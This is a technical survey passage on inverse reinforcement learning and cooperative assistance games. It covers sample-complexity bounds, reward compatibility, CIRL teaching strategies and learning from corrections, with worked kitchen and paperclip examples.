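Ng and Russell's conditions require certain weighted sums of the state rewards, with weights that come from the transition probabilities, not to be negative. Komanduru and Honorio distinguish three cases:

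- No reward function satisfies all the conditions, apart from one that gives 0 to every state.
- Other reward functions satisfy them, but at least one weighted sum is always exactly 0.
- Some reward function makes every weighted sum positive.

If a sum is always 0, no finite number of samples is enough, because the smallest error in the estimated weights can make it negative. Komanduru and Honorio therefore assume that some reward R* makes every sum at least β, where β is positive and the absolute rewards add up to 1. From the estimated weights, their method selects the reward with the smallest absolute total for which every sum is at least 1. This reward works in the true environment if no weight is wrong by more than β/2:

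1. If the largest error in any weight is x, the estimated sums for R* are at least β − x. Dividing R* by β − x gives a reward that passes the estimated test.
2. The method selects the reward with the smallest absolute total, so that total is at most 1/(β − x).
3. Replacing the estimated weights with the true ones lowers each sum by at most x/(β − x). The sums started at 1 or more, so they can't become negative if x is at most β/2.

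Komanduru and Honorio summarise the number of samples as growing like n² log(nk), for n states and k actions. The full formula is

m = 64/(αβ²) × [((n − 1)γ + 1)/(1 − γ)²]² × log(4nk/δ),

where α is a lower limit on the chance of reaching any given state in one step from the start. These chances add up to at most 1, so α can't exceed 1/n, and the requirement grows at least as fast as n³ log(nk). It also grows as 1/β², so a small margin can matter more than the number of states.

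In one of the simulations, with seven states, seven actions, γ = 0.1 and β = 0.0032, the formula requires at least 1.4 billion samples for 95 percent confidence, but the method succeeded in almost every trial with about 19 million, or roughly n² log(nk)/β². Ng and Russell's original method did far worse with the same estimated probabilities, often returning a reward that did not make the observed policy optimal in the true environment.

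*A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2021) proves the converse result. It constructs a family of environments in which one action leads to every state with equal probability and the other deviates slightly from this, in a different way in each environment. Each environment comes with a reward that fits only that environment. Unless the learner's record has on the order of n log n steps, where n is the number of states, the learner will pick the wrong environment, and therefore a reward that doesn't fit, at least half the time.

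The gap between n log n and n² log(nk) is larger than it looks because the two figures don't refer to the same β. In the environments used for the n log n result, β shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−3/2). Substituting this β into the formula for m gives a requirement that grows like n⁶ log n. With 100 states, γ = 0.1 and even odds of success, the lower bound is 47 steps of one long record, and the sufficient number of samples is about 17 trillion.

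Another version of the lower bound allows smaller values of the margin β and grows as log n/(n²β²). Like the upper bound, it quadruples when β is halved. For the simulation with seven states, it is about 370 steps. Komanduru and Honorio tested five methods, and all failed more than half the time with that many steps or fewer. The methods' success rates rose only with much longer records, so the bound is correct but probably far from tight.

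### Exploring and working from records

A generative model is rarely available outside a simulator. Without one, someone has to let the kitchen get dirty to find out what resting does to a dirty kitchen. In larger environments, some states may be almost impossible to reach, so no learner could be sure of the rewards there to within ε. Metelli and colleagues suggest weighting the error in each state by how often a policy visits it, then taking the largest weighted error over all policies. Errors in almost unreachable states then have little effect.

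AceIRL, the algorithm in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, works without a generative model. It tracks which rewards are still plausible and chooses how to explore next to reduce the uncertainty that matters most for planning. Metelli and colleagues give its sample complexity as H⁵SA/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. This lacks the extra factor of S, but the goal is also easier, because AceIRL's guarantee compares each set of rewards with one reference reward from the other instead of covering every reward in both. The reward it recovers may also exceed any limit fixed in advance.

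A learner with only recorded data can't choose what to try next. In *Offline Inverse RL*, Lazzati and colleagues deal with this by describing two sets of rewards. The inner set contains the rewards that fit in every environment consistent with the data, and the outer set contains those that fit in at least one.

Suppose a record shows Maya washing up in clean and dirty kitchens but contains no evening of rest, so q could be anything from 0 to 1. Her reward, with D = 3 and an effort of 2, is in the outer set because it fits the record if q is 0. It isn't in the inner set, because if q were 1 the kitchen would always get clean anyway and she would have no reason to wash up. Tom's reward is in the inner set, since someone who enjoys washing up will do it whatever the flatmate does. If the observer learns that q is at most 0.1, Maya's reward joins the inner set, because 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 is more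 than 2.

With a finite record, even the transitions that appear are uncertain. PIRLO, one of Lazzati and colleagues' algorithms, therefore shrinks the inner set and enlarges the outer set, so that very probably the true inner set contains the estimated one and the true outer set lies within its estimate. Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, borrow a similar pessimism from ordinary offline reinforcement learning, where a planner treats poorly recorded actions as worse than they appear. Their guarantees apply to records that cover the relevant states and actions well enough.

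### Grading rewards instead of accepting or rejecting them

The feasible set treats a reward under which the person is almost optimal in the same way as one under which the person's behaviour is absurd. It excludes both. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How Does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, replace this yes-or-no test with a measure that they call reward compatibility. For a candidate reward, they compute

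best possible total reward − total reward of the observed policy.

A score of 0 means the observed policy is optimal from the starting state, and a higher score means a worse fit. Suppose Maya always washes up, resting always leaves the kitchen dirty, and the kitchen starts clean. With an effort of 2 and γ = 0.9, a reward with D = 3 scores 0. A reward with D = 2.2 falls just outside the feasible set but scores only 0.2, while one with D = 0 scores 20.

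The difference matters most when there are too many states to visit. In a linear MDP, each state and action has a list of d known features, and the reward and the probability of each next state are weighted sums of those features. Ordinary reinforcement learning can use this structure so that the amount of data it needs depends on d, not on the number of states. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli show that the same structure isn't enough to estimate the feasible set efficiently. For instance, to check that a person acts optimally in every state, a learner would have to learn what the person does in every state.

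Testing whether a candidate reward is compatible with the demonstrations requires only two reward totals. The CATY-IRL algorithm first explores the environment without using any reward. For each candidate, it then estimates the highest achievable total, subtracts the total that the demonstrations earn, and accepts the candidate if the difference is below a chosen threshold. In linear MDPs, the number of samples it needs doesn't depend on the number of states.

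The learner still has to propose the candidates, and rewards that fit equally well get the same score. For example, Maya's reward, Tom's reward and a constant reward all score 0.

### Whether IRL is harder than ordinary reinforcement learning

If the reward is known, finding a nearly optimal policy takes on the order of H³SA log(1/δ)/ε² samples in the worst case. Estimating the feasible set replaces log(1/δ) with S + log(1/δ). With 100 states and δ = 1/32, this makes the expression about 30 times as large, ignoring constant factors.

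Like inferring a person's goals, reward-free exploration requires these extra samples. In reward-free exploration, a learner explores an environment first and receives a reward function only afterwards, when it can no longer collect data. Metelli and colleagues report that the best known algorithm also needs on the order of H³SA(log(1/δ) + S)/ε² samples, ignoring logarithmic factors. In both problems, the learner has to know the environment well enough for any reward. A learner that checks only one candidate reward, fixed in advance, can avoid most of the extra samples.

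However, ε has different meanings in these formulas. In ordinary reinforcement learning and reward-free exploration, it is a loss in total reward over all H steps. In the bound for the feasible set, it is an error in the reward for a single step, which can cause a total loss of up to 2Hε. To guarantee a total loss of at most ε in this way, the learner must estimate the rewards to within ε/(2H), which multiplies the number of samples by 4H², or 1,600 when H = 20.

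IRL can require more data about the environment than ordinary reinforcement learning, but the amount grows only polynomially in H, S, A and 1/ε. The greater difference is that an ordinary learner that knows the reward and the transition probabilities can compute the best policy, while an observer with complete data about Maya's kitchen still could not tell her reward from Tom's.

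## How cooperation changes the inference

So far, Maya has behaved as if nobody were learning from her. If she knows that a machine is trying to help, she can choose her actions partly to inform it, and the machine can interpret them with that in mind. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes this situation as a game between a human and a robot.

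### The CIRL game

In a CIRL game, each player has their own set of actions, and the next state and the reward can depend on what both of them do. The reward function also contains a parameter θ, which represents what the human wants and comes from a set Θ of possibilities. Before the game starts, chance draws the first state and θ from a distribution that both players know, but only the human sees θ. Each round then has three steps:

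1. Both players see the present state, and each chooses an action.
2. Both receive the same reward, which depends on the state, the two actions and θ. The robot's choices can depend only on the states and actions so far, so it can't work out θ from the reward.
3. Each player sees what the other did, and chance draws the next state.

The robot always tries to maximize the human's reward, and it learns θ only because that helps. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast this with a robot that adopts the human's reward as its own, and so wants coffee for itself after watching people in the morning.

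Cooperation can distinguish Maya's reward from Tom's, which no record of their evenings alone could do. Suppose the kitchen starts clean, and a robot watches for one evening before deciding whether to take over the washing-up permanently from the next evening. It considers Maya's reward and Tom's equally likely. Taking over would give Maya a clean kitchen without the effort, but would deprive Tom of the one thing he enjoys there.

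| First evening | Robot's decision | Total for Maya | Total for Tom | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both would wash up | Always takes over | 28 | 0.7 | 14.35 |
| Maya would rest, Tom would wash up | Takes over only if the person rests | 27.3 | 7 | 17.15 |

In the first row, the person behaves as if the robot weren't there. The robot learns nothing and takes over, because never taking over would give an average of only 8.5. In the second row, the person and the robot have agreed in advance that resting signals Maya's reward. Maya loses 0.7 by following the agreement, but the robot can now tell when to leave Tom alone.

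### A smaller planning problem

Games where players have different information are usually very hard to solve, because each player's best action can depend on everything the other has seen. General algorithms for cooperative games of this kind take doubly exponential time. A CIRL game is easier because the human's only private information is θ, which never changes.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to turn the game into a planning problem for a single decision-maker, a coordinator who sees everything except θ. In each round, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a rule that assigns an action to every possible θ. The human applies the rule to the true θ. The coordinator sees the resulting action and updates the probability of each θ by Bayes' rule.

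The coordinator's problem has |S|·|Θ| hidden states, one for each combination of a world state and a value of θ. With two kitchen states and two possible rewards, there are four.

There is an optimal pair of policies in which the robot considers only the present state and its current probabilities for θ, and the human considers these and θ itself. The robot doesn't need to remember the history of the game, because what happens next depends only on the present state and the players' actions, and the robot's probabilities already reflect everything the history reveals about θ.

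The number of possible rules is still a problem. If the human has three actions and there are six possible values of θ, the coordinator must choose among 3⁶ = 729 rules in every round. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) gives an algorithm that avoids trying them all. The algorithm plans backwards from the end of the game, so each robot plan it evaluates already specifies how the robot would respond to each human action. It can then compute the human's best action separately for each θ.

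This reduces the time and memory for each planning step by a factor of |human actions| to the power |Θ|, and the resulting policies are still optimal. The method also works for a soft-optimal human, as long as her Q-values take the robot's plan into account. In a cooking game with two ingredients and three possible recipes, the standard algorithm took 395 seconds and the new one took 0.11 seconds. With four recipes, the standard algorithm ran out of memory, while the new one took 0.16 seconds.

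These results concern computation, not the number of human choices that the robot must observe. A faster planner finds the same policies sooner, but a robot that follows them still sees only one human action per round. The number of rounds needed is a separate question, for which Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, give the first provably efficient learning algorithms in repeated games. ("Assistance game" is another name for a CIRL game.)

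### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a small example to show that expert behaviour isn't always the best way to teach. Each paperclip is worth θ to a human and each staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot starts with a uniform prior over θ between 0 and 1. The human first makes two items in any combination, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

An expert who ignores the robot makes two of whichever item she prefers, and makes one of each only if θ is exactly ½. If she makes two staples, the robot concludes that θ is below ½, with an average of ¼. The reward is proportional to the number of items, so the robot does best to plan for this average and make 90 staples. The total reward is 2(1 − θ) + 90(1 − θ) = 92(1 − θ).

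If she makes one of each instead, the robot concludes that θ is close to ½ and makes 50 of each, for a total of 1 + 50 = 51. At θ = 0.49, this costs her 0.02 on her own turn but gains 4.1 on the robot's. The two choices are equally good when

92(1 − θ) = 51, or θ = 41/92 ≈ 0.446.

By symmetry, she should make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92. Making 50 of each is still the robot's best response, because the average θ in this range is ½, which makes 50 of each worth 50 and 90 of one item worth only 45.

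The table compares these strategies with two others. Its figures are calculated from the rules of the game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report only the thresholds.

| How the human chooses | Information in her choice | Average total reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As an expert | 1 bit | 69.00 |
| Teaching, with thresholds at 41/92 and 51/92 | 1.39 bits | 69.27 |
| With thresholds at ⅓ and ⅔ | 1.58 bits | 68.11 |
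| As she likes, with a robot that already knows θ | – | 69.28 |

Teaching raises the average by only 0.4 percent, because it changes the human's choice for only 11 percent of the values of θ. But it achieves almost as much as a robot could by knowing θ exactly. Thresholds at ⅓ and ⅔ convey the most information but give the worst result, because people with a clear preference for one item then get 50 of each. The human does best by conveying the information that improves the robot's decision, even if she could convey more.

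### Demonstrations that teach

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching in a larger simulated task. A simulated human steered a robot around a grid for half the available time. The robot inferred the reward by maximum entropy IRL and then acted alone from a random starting point. The reward was a weighted sum of 3 or 10 known features, each centred on a point on the map, and the experiment used 500 randomly drawn sets of weights.

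The expert demonstrator simply maximised reward. The instructive demonstrator chose the path with the highest value of

reward − η × (squared distance between the path's feature totals and the target totals).

The target totals are what the robot would expect, on average, from someone with the true weights, and η sets how much reward the demonstrator gives up to match them. On a map with two areas of high reward, the instructive demonstrator visited both. The expert went straight to the better area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the map.

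The researchers compared the demonstrations on three measures:

- the robot's regret, which is the reward it lost by planning with the inferred weights instead of the true ones;
- the KL divergence between the paths predicted by the inferred and the true weights;
- the distance between the inferred and the true rewards.

Instructive demonstrations gave better results on all three measures, with both 3 and 10 features. On the last two measures, their advantage was greater with 3 features, which the researchers take as a sign that fewer features are easier to teach. Both demonstrators had the same number of steps, so in this case teaching made each human action more informative. However, the simulated human knew exactly how the robot learned, which few real people would know.

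A further test varied how noisy the robot expected the human to be. Regret was lowest when the robot expected moderate noise, much as a passive observer learns most from a person whose choices are moderately noisy. At either extreme, the robot expects the same behaviour under many different rewards, so the human can't show which reward is hers.

In Malik and colleagues' cooking game, the robot can learn what the human wants even when she does nothing. She wants either a sandwich (one meat, two bread) or soup (one meat, one bread, two tomatoes). In each round, she and the robot can both add one ingredient or wait. If she acts as though she were cooking alone, she may start with bread or meat, which both recipes need, so the robot has to guess. In the cooperative solution, she starts with tomatoes if she wants soup and waits if she wants a sandwich. In the three-ingredient games that Malik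 and colleagues tested, cooperating pairs always made the right recipe, while pairs using ordinary IRL failed up to half the time.

The same researchers ran a pilot study in which 12 people played with both kinds of robot. The cooperative robot was more successful with five possible recipes, but there was no clear difference with two, three or four. Ten of the 12 preferred it. The researchers had told participants which robot expected to be taught, yet many described behaving similarly with both. One said she always chose ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as quickly as possible. This suggests some people teach without being asked, though the sample was tiny and each game lasted only two rounds.

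### What cooperation leaves undetermined

The robot can only infer rewards in Θ. Suppose Priya likes a clean kitchen as much as Maya does but can't stand the noise the robot makes. If Θ contains only Maya's reward and Tom's, the robot can't infer Priya's whatever she does, because Bayes' rule never raises a probability of zero. She can still keep the robot away by washing up on the first evening, as Tom would, but the robot will then have inferred the wrong reward.

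The game also gives the human no reason to distinguish between rewards that call for the same joint behaviour. In the paperclip game, she makes two staples and the robot makes 90 whether θ is 0.1 or 0.3. The difference matters only if the robot's options change. Suppose it can now also make a mix of 60 paperclips and 70 staples. At θ = 0.3, this mix is worth 67, compared with 63 for 90 staples. But a robot that has only seen her make two staples estimates θ at about 0.22, so it still makes 90 staples.

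A third problem is that a signal's meaning may depend on an agreement. Maya and Tom could reverse their code, so that washing up means Maya's reward and resting means Tom's. Tom would then lose the 0.7, and the average would again be 17.15. But if the person uses one code and the robot the other, the average falls to 5.0, which is lower than if the robot never took over. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave the choice between several optimal pairs of policies to future work. Their optimal pair is the best the players can achieve if they coordinate perfectly before the human learns θ.

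Ordinary behaviour sometimes suggests a code. In an example from *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and each have one more to place. One target shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top. If the person ignores the robot, she always places her block at the side for the first shape, and is equally likely to choose the side or the top for the second.

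Suppose the robot initially gives the all-side shape a probability of b. After seeing her place a block at the side, it raises this to

b ÷ [b + ½(1 − b)] = 2b/(1 + b).

With b = 0.2 the result is only ⅓, so the robot puts its own block on top and completes the wrong shape. If she had placed her block on top, the robot would have put its block at the side, and the shape would still have been wrong. Assuming she is more rational doesn't help, because both placements are perfectly rational for someone who wants the mixed shape.

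The robot can do better by considering how she would choose if she expected it to learn from her. If she wanted the mixed shape, she would place her block on top, because that indicates the mixed shape more clearly without reducing her reward. The robot can therefore infer from a block at the side that she wants the all-side shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives an optimal pair of policies in games where it produces a distinct signal for every goal with no loss of reward. They compare such a set of signals to a Schelling focal point, a solution that people settle on without communicating because it stands out.

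This reasoning doesn't help in Maya's kitchen. A robot that expects ordinary behaviour learns nothing from the first evening, whatever the person does. Neither Maya nor Tom would give up 0.7 for a signal that the robot ignores, so both would wash up, and the robot would again have nothing to learn from. For the robot to learn from the first evening, they would have to agree on a code with it in some other way, such as by talking.

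### Mistaking ordinary behaviour for teaching

A robot that expects to be taught may meet someone who isn't teaching. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, compare this mistake with the opposite one. They call a human literal if she simply pursues her reward, and pedagogic if she chooses actions to inform a literal robot. A literal robot responds in the best way to a literal human, and a pedagogic robot to a pedagogic human. In any game where both players receive the same reward, the four pairs then rank as follows, from best to worst:

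1. A pedagogic human with a pedagogic robot.
2. A pedagogic human with a literal robot. This can't beat the pair above, because the pedagogic robot is the best response to this human.
3. A literal human with a literal robot. This can't beat the pair above, because Milli and Dragan assume that a pedagogic human does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal human does.
4. A literal human with a pedagogic robot. This can't beat the pair above, because the literal robot is the best response to this human.

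Mistaking literal behaviour for teaching therefore does at least as much harm as the reverse. In the kitchen, suppose the robot expects Maya to signal her reward by resting, but Maya doesn't know this. She washes up as usual, so the robot concludes that she has Tom's reward and leaves the washing up to her from then on. If Tom doesn't know about the signal either, the average is 8.5, compared with 14.35 for a robot that expects no signals.

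Milli and Dragan also tested both robots on data that Ho and colleagues had collected from 60 people in 2016. The participants moved through a grid towards a goal worth 10 points. Each of three tile colours was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty, which gave eight possible reward functions. Some participants earned only the points from their own path. Others knew that another person would learn from their path, and also earned that learner's points.

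As the theory predicts, the pedagogic robot did worse with literal people than the literal robot did with people who were trying to teach. But even with people who were trying to teach, the pedagogic robot was slightly less accurate than the literal robot, though the difference was not statistically significant.

One reason is that people differ. The pedagogic model fit better than the literal model for only 70 percent of the people who were trying to teach. In simulations with this mixture of people, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90 percent, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pedagogic robot was still more accurate in these simulations, so Milli and Dragan conclude that people must also depart from the pedagogic model in ways they hadn't identified.

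Giving the pedagogic robot a model that predicted people better made no difference. Milli and Dragan show with a small example that a better prediction can even lead to a worse inference. Suppose people have one of two goals, and the robot sees nine actions:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goal A | 2 times | 1 time | 0 times |
| Goal B | 0 times | 2 times | 4 times |

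The accurate model assigns the actions exactly these frequencies, so action 2 has a probability of one third under either goal and gives no evidence about which goal the person has. A second model wrongly assigns action 2 a probability of two thirds under goal B. The nine recorded actions are only a quarter as probable under this model, but it treats action 2 as evidence for goal B, which is the right goal in two of the three cases where action 2 occurs. It assigns a joint probability of 0.148 to the right goals in all nine cases, compared with 0.125 for the accurate model. This is consistent with the bound by Hong and colleagues, which limits the inference error but doesn't guarantee that better prediction always reduces it.

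Milli and Dragan suggest making robots easier to teach, perhaps by keeping them simple, instead of relying on more elaborate assumptions about people. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac respond that a robot that expects to be taught reacts more strongly to what the person does, which gives her more control even if its model of her is inaccurate. Their block example supports this for people who know how to use that control, but doesn't test it for the people Milli and Dragan are worried about, who don't.

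### An assistant for ten to the power of 400 goals

A robot that can learn from records how people behave doesn't have to choose between a literal and a pedagogic model. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach in an assistance game based on Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. A person sees the plan of a house and builds it with the help of an assistant that can't see the plan. Correctly placing or removing a block earns 1 point, and doing so incorrectly loses 1.

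The game has over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier studies of assistance games. If all of them were equally likely, finding the right one would take about 1,330 yes-or-no questions. But houses have regular features such as walls and roofs, so the assistant can infer a lot about the rest from a few blocks. It can also help before it knows the whole plan, for instance by digging the foundation.

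An assistant can act before it knows the human's goal, whereas in reward learning a machine first infers a reward and then optimises it. Shah, Freire and colleagues compared the two approaches in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020). According to Laidlaw and colleagues, the paper showed that once the human's policy is fixed, finding the best assistant is a single-agent planning problem with a hidden state. The assistant can then weigh helping now against waiting for more information. But a human with a fixed policy doesn't adapt her teaching to the assistant, so solving this problem doesn't solve the full CIRL game.

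Laidlaw and colleagues needed a model of the human for this, and built it from recordings of only five people building houses in 18 sessions. The people worked alone in half of the sessions and with an experienced player as the assistant in the other half. The researchers compared several models on how well each predicted people's actions and how quickly each built. Models that only maximised reward predicted people poorly and built much too fast. Models that only imitated the recorded actions predicted well but built too slowly, because small errors accumulated. The best model combined imitation with planning, and completed 75 percent of a house in ten minutes, compared with 80 percent for the people.

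The assistant could then practice with this simulated human for as long as training required. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to do almost nothing, because most of its early guesses lost points. The researchers' algorithm, AssistanceZero, trains a neural network to predict the goal and the human's next action, and uses these predictions to plan. On houses not seen in training, the resulting assistant placed about 26 percent of the structure and reduced the simulated human's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate the experienced player reduced them only to 241.

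Sixteen people then each built one house under four conditions, in varying order. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated its helpfulness at 3.1 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. They were particularly impressed by how it learned from corrections. When the assistant built a wall too high and the person removed one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

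Eighteen sessions were enough here partly because the researchers gave each participant a plan, so they already knew what everyone wanted. They also had a large collection of houses to learn from about what people tend to build, and the houses in the final test came from the same collection. The study therefore doesn't show how well the assistant would help someone who wanted to build something other than a house.

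## Bounds on learning a human's reward through cooperation

However well a person teaches, a short record of her actions can distinguish only a limited number of reward functions. If she picks one of M actions at each of T steps, there are at most Mᵀ different records she can produce. A machine that draws its conclusion from the record can therefore reach at most Mᵀ different conclusions. In bits, her choices carry at most

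T log₂ M.

Suppose a reward function has 50 weights, each of which can take 100 levels. Distinguishing all the possibilities takes 50 × log₂ 100, or about 332 bits. One choice among five actions carries at most 2.32 bits, so the person must make at least 144 choices. This bound comes from counting, so it holds even if the person and the machine agreed on a perfect code in advance and the machine has unlimited computing power. It also holds if the machine picks each situation based on the person's earlier choices, because each choice still has only five possible values.

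Noise raises the number of interactions needed. Suppose Maya and a robot agree on a code in which she signals by washing up or resting, but she gives the wrong signal on a third of evenings. Each evening then carries about 0.08 bits instead of 1, so a long message takes at least 12 evenings per bit. Prior knowledge lowers the number, as knowledge of what houses usually look like did for the assistant in Minecraft. The number also falls if the robot only has to choose the right help, without identifying the exact reward function, because many reward functions may call for the same help.

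### One action that settles the goal

A single choice among M actions can distinguish at most M goals. This limits the one-round teaching that Lazarski and Fernández Fisac describe, in which the human picks her action assuming the robot will interpret it with ordinary IRL. For this teaching to work, she must be able to signal each goal with a different action without giving up reward. They call games that allow this "action-separable". The example with 50 weights would need 10¹⁰⁰ different actions.

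The result also assumes a human who hardly ever makes mistakes. In the block-stacking example, suppose the robot initially gives the all-side shape a probability of 20 percent and then sees the person place her block at the side. By the paper's formulas, with a temperature of 1 for the robot she imagines, the probability rises to 95 percent if her own temperature is 0.1. If her temperature is 1, it rises only to 31 percent, and the robot still completes the wrong shape. A block at the side is weak evidence in that case because someone who wants the mixed shape expects to gain only 0.44 by placing her block on top, and so she places it at the side 39 percent of the time.

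### A teacher who chooses the examples

A teacher can convey more per demonstration if she also chooses the situations. Suppose a commuter can take a bus or a faster taxi, and the taxi's extra fare is a whole number of euros from 1 to 100. She chooses perfectly and would pay up to 37 euros. The number of choices needed to find this limit depends on who picks the fares:

| Who picks the fares | Choices needed |
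| --- | --- |
| Chance | 150 on average |
| The learner, halving the range each time | At most 7 |
| A teacher who knows the limit | 2 |

The teacher shows the commuter accepting a fare of 37 and refusing one of 38. Two choices between a bus and a taxi carry at most 2 bits, yet they identify one of 101 possible limits, which takes 6.7 bits. The rest of the information comes from the teacher's selection of fares. With 100 fares and two options, each demonstration is one of 200 possibilities and can carry up to 7.6 bits. The learner doesn't need to know that it has a teacher, because the two choices establish the limit regardless of how they came about.

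Cakmak and Lopes (2012), in *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks*, extended this idea from single decisions to sequences of them. Their algorithm selects the demonstrations that eliminate as many of the remaining reward weights as possible, measured by volume. Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the selection into a covering problem:

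1. Write down the inequalities that make the teacher's policy optimal, as Ng and Russell did.
2. Discard every inequality that follows from the others.
3. For each possible demonstration, list the remaining inequalities that it would reveal.
4. Repeatedly pick the demonstration that reveals the most inequalities not yet covered, until none is left.

Suppose the best possible teacher needs k demonstrations. At every step of the greedy selection, some demonstration must then cover at least 1/k of the inequalities still missing. After k steps, the fraction still missing is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ, which is always below 1/e, or about 37 percent. The factor 1 − 1/e therefore describes how much the first k demonstrations cover, although Brown and Niekum call their method a (1 − 1/e)-approximation to the minimum number of demonstrations. Covering all n inequalities takes about k log n steps, so the total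 number of demonstrations can exceed the minimum by a logarithmic factor.

Finding the exact minimum number of demonstrations can be much harder. *Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent* (2023) studies a learner that copies actions by a linear rule without inferring a reward. It proves that finding the smallest set of demonstrations for this learner is as hard as the general covering problem, which has no known efficient algorithm. Greedy selection finds a set larger than the minimum by at most a factor that grows only with the logarithm of the number of actions.

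Even a perfect teacher can't reveal more than her complete policy would. Maya's kitchen has two inequalities, so washing up once in a clean kitchen and once in a dirty one teaches everything her optimal behaviour there can teach, but Tom's reward and the constant reward still fit that behaviour. The selection algorithms need the reward function as an input, so anyone who can run one could give the learner the reward function directly. The algorithms are more useful as benchmarks for other methods and as a source of advice. Cakmak and Lopes used theirs to write instructions for human teachers on choosing examples, and a user study showed that the instructions helped.

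### Learning from mistakes

Most people won't plan a course of demonstrations, but they may correct a machine when it makes a mistake. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) study a machine that acts for a person in a series of tasks. When its policy is noticeably worse than hers would have been, she is surprised and shows it the optimal policy for that task; otherwise she shows it nothing. The machine's goal is to keep the total number of surprises low, with no guarantee that the tasks will be informative.

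With one unknown, the machine can act as if the value were at the midpoint of the remaining range. Suppose it orders transport for the commuter, and her limit for a taxi fare could be anywhere between 0 and 100 euros. The machine acts as if the limit were 50. If she objects to a taxi at 45, her limit is below 45. If she objects to a bus when the taxi costs 60, her limit is at least 60. Each such objection removes at least half the range.

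Amin, Jiang and Singh prove an upper bound on the number of surprises without any assumption about the tasks, and a corresponding lower bound. The textbook ellipsoid method shows how large such bounds are when the reward is a weighted sum of d known features. Let θ* be the true weights, θ̂ the machine's guess, and Δ the difference in feature totals between the person's policy and the machine's. Scale the features so that Δ has a length of at most 2. The argument has four steps:

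1. The machine's policy was the best one for θ̂ but loses more than ε by θ*. Therefore (θ* − θ̂) · Δ > ε.
2. This inequality puts θ* on one side of a flat surface through θ̂. If the machine keeps an ellipsoid of possible weights and always guesses its centre, each surprise rules out half of it.
3. The smallest ellipsoid around the remaining half has at most e^(−1/(2(d+1))) times the old volume.
4. Weights within ε/2 of θ* satisfy every such inequality, so a ball of that radius always remains. If the machine started with a ball of radius R, the number of surprises is at most 2d(d + 1) log(2R/ε).

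For 50 weights between −1 and 1 and ε = 0.1, this gives about 25,000 surprises. It grows roughly as d² log(d/ε).

For a lower bound, suppose that each task involves only one weight. The machine must choose between an option worth that weight and an option whose known value is the middle of the remaining range. Whichever it picks, some weight in the range makes the choice wrong by more than ε. Any machine that follows a fixed rule will therefore surprise some person three times per weight, or 150 times in total. This bound grows as d log(1/ε). The gap between 150 and 25,000 is wide, but both numbers are finite however many tasks the machine faces.

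Limiting how many times the machine surprises the human doesn't limit how long it takes to learn. The machine may complete 10,000 easy tasks without learning anything and then make a mistake. If it only works in Maya's original kitchen, it can stop surprising her without learning to tell her reward from Tom's.

Amin, Jiang and Singh extend their results to people who show sample runs instead of complete policies. They also study a machine that can't change the environment but can choose known rewards to add to the person's own. In Maya's kitchen, the machine could measure how much she loses by resting by offering her payments to rest, but Tom would respond to every payment in the same way she does.

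### A machine that changes the situation

A machine that shares an environment with a person can often change the consequences of that person's actions. A robot in Maya's kitchen could take the flatmate's place by promising to wash up on half the evenings when she rests. This single promise would let the robot distinguish her reward from Tom's.

*Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022) analyses this kind of learning. At the start of each episode, the machine announces its policy, and the human responds with her own. Each announced policy effectively gives the human a new environment with the same reward.

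They prove that if the human responds optimally and the machine can create any transition probabilities, a single announcement can be enough to determine a state-only reward up to scale and an added constant. Indifference makes this possible, as it did with Amin and Singh's gambles between the best and worst states. Amin and Singh's observer had to adjust the odds over several environments, but with the right odds, one environment is enough. If the human chooses the sure state in one room and the gamble in another room with the same options, she must value the sure state and the gamble equally.

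The machine would already have to know the reward to choose the right odds. The theorem therefore shows that an ideal environment exists, but not that a machine can find it at once. Kleine Büning and colleagues conclude that such a machine can test any guess about the reward in a single episode.

Few machines have that much control, but good cooperation doesn't always require it. Kleine Büning and colleagues give an algorithm for machines with less control. In each episode, the machine picks a reward that fits all of the human's responses so far, plans the best joint behaviour for that reward, and announces its half of the plan. Her response then rules out further rewards. The average regret converges to zero if she breaks ties at random and if, whenever a candidate reward leads to a bad joint policy, one of her optimal responses to the machine's half contradicts that candidate. A robot that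 can't affect the kitchen at all may fail the second condition. Kleine Büning and colleagues give no rate of convergence, and they leave open how regret depends on the machine's power over transitions.

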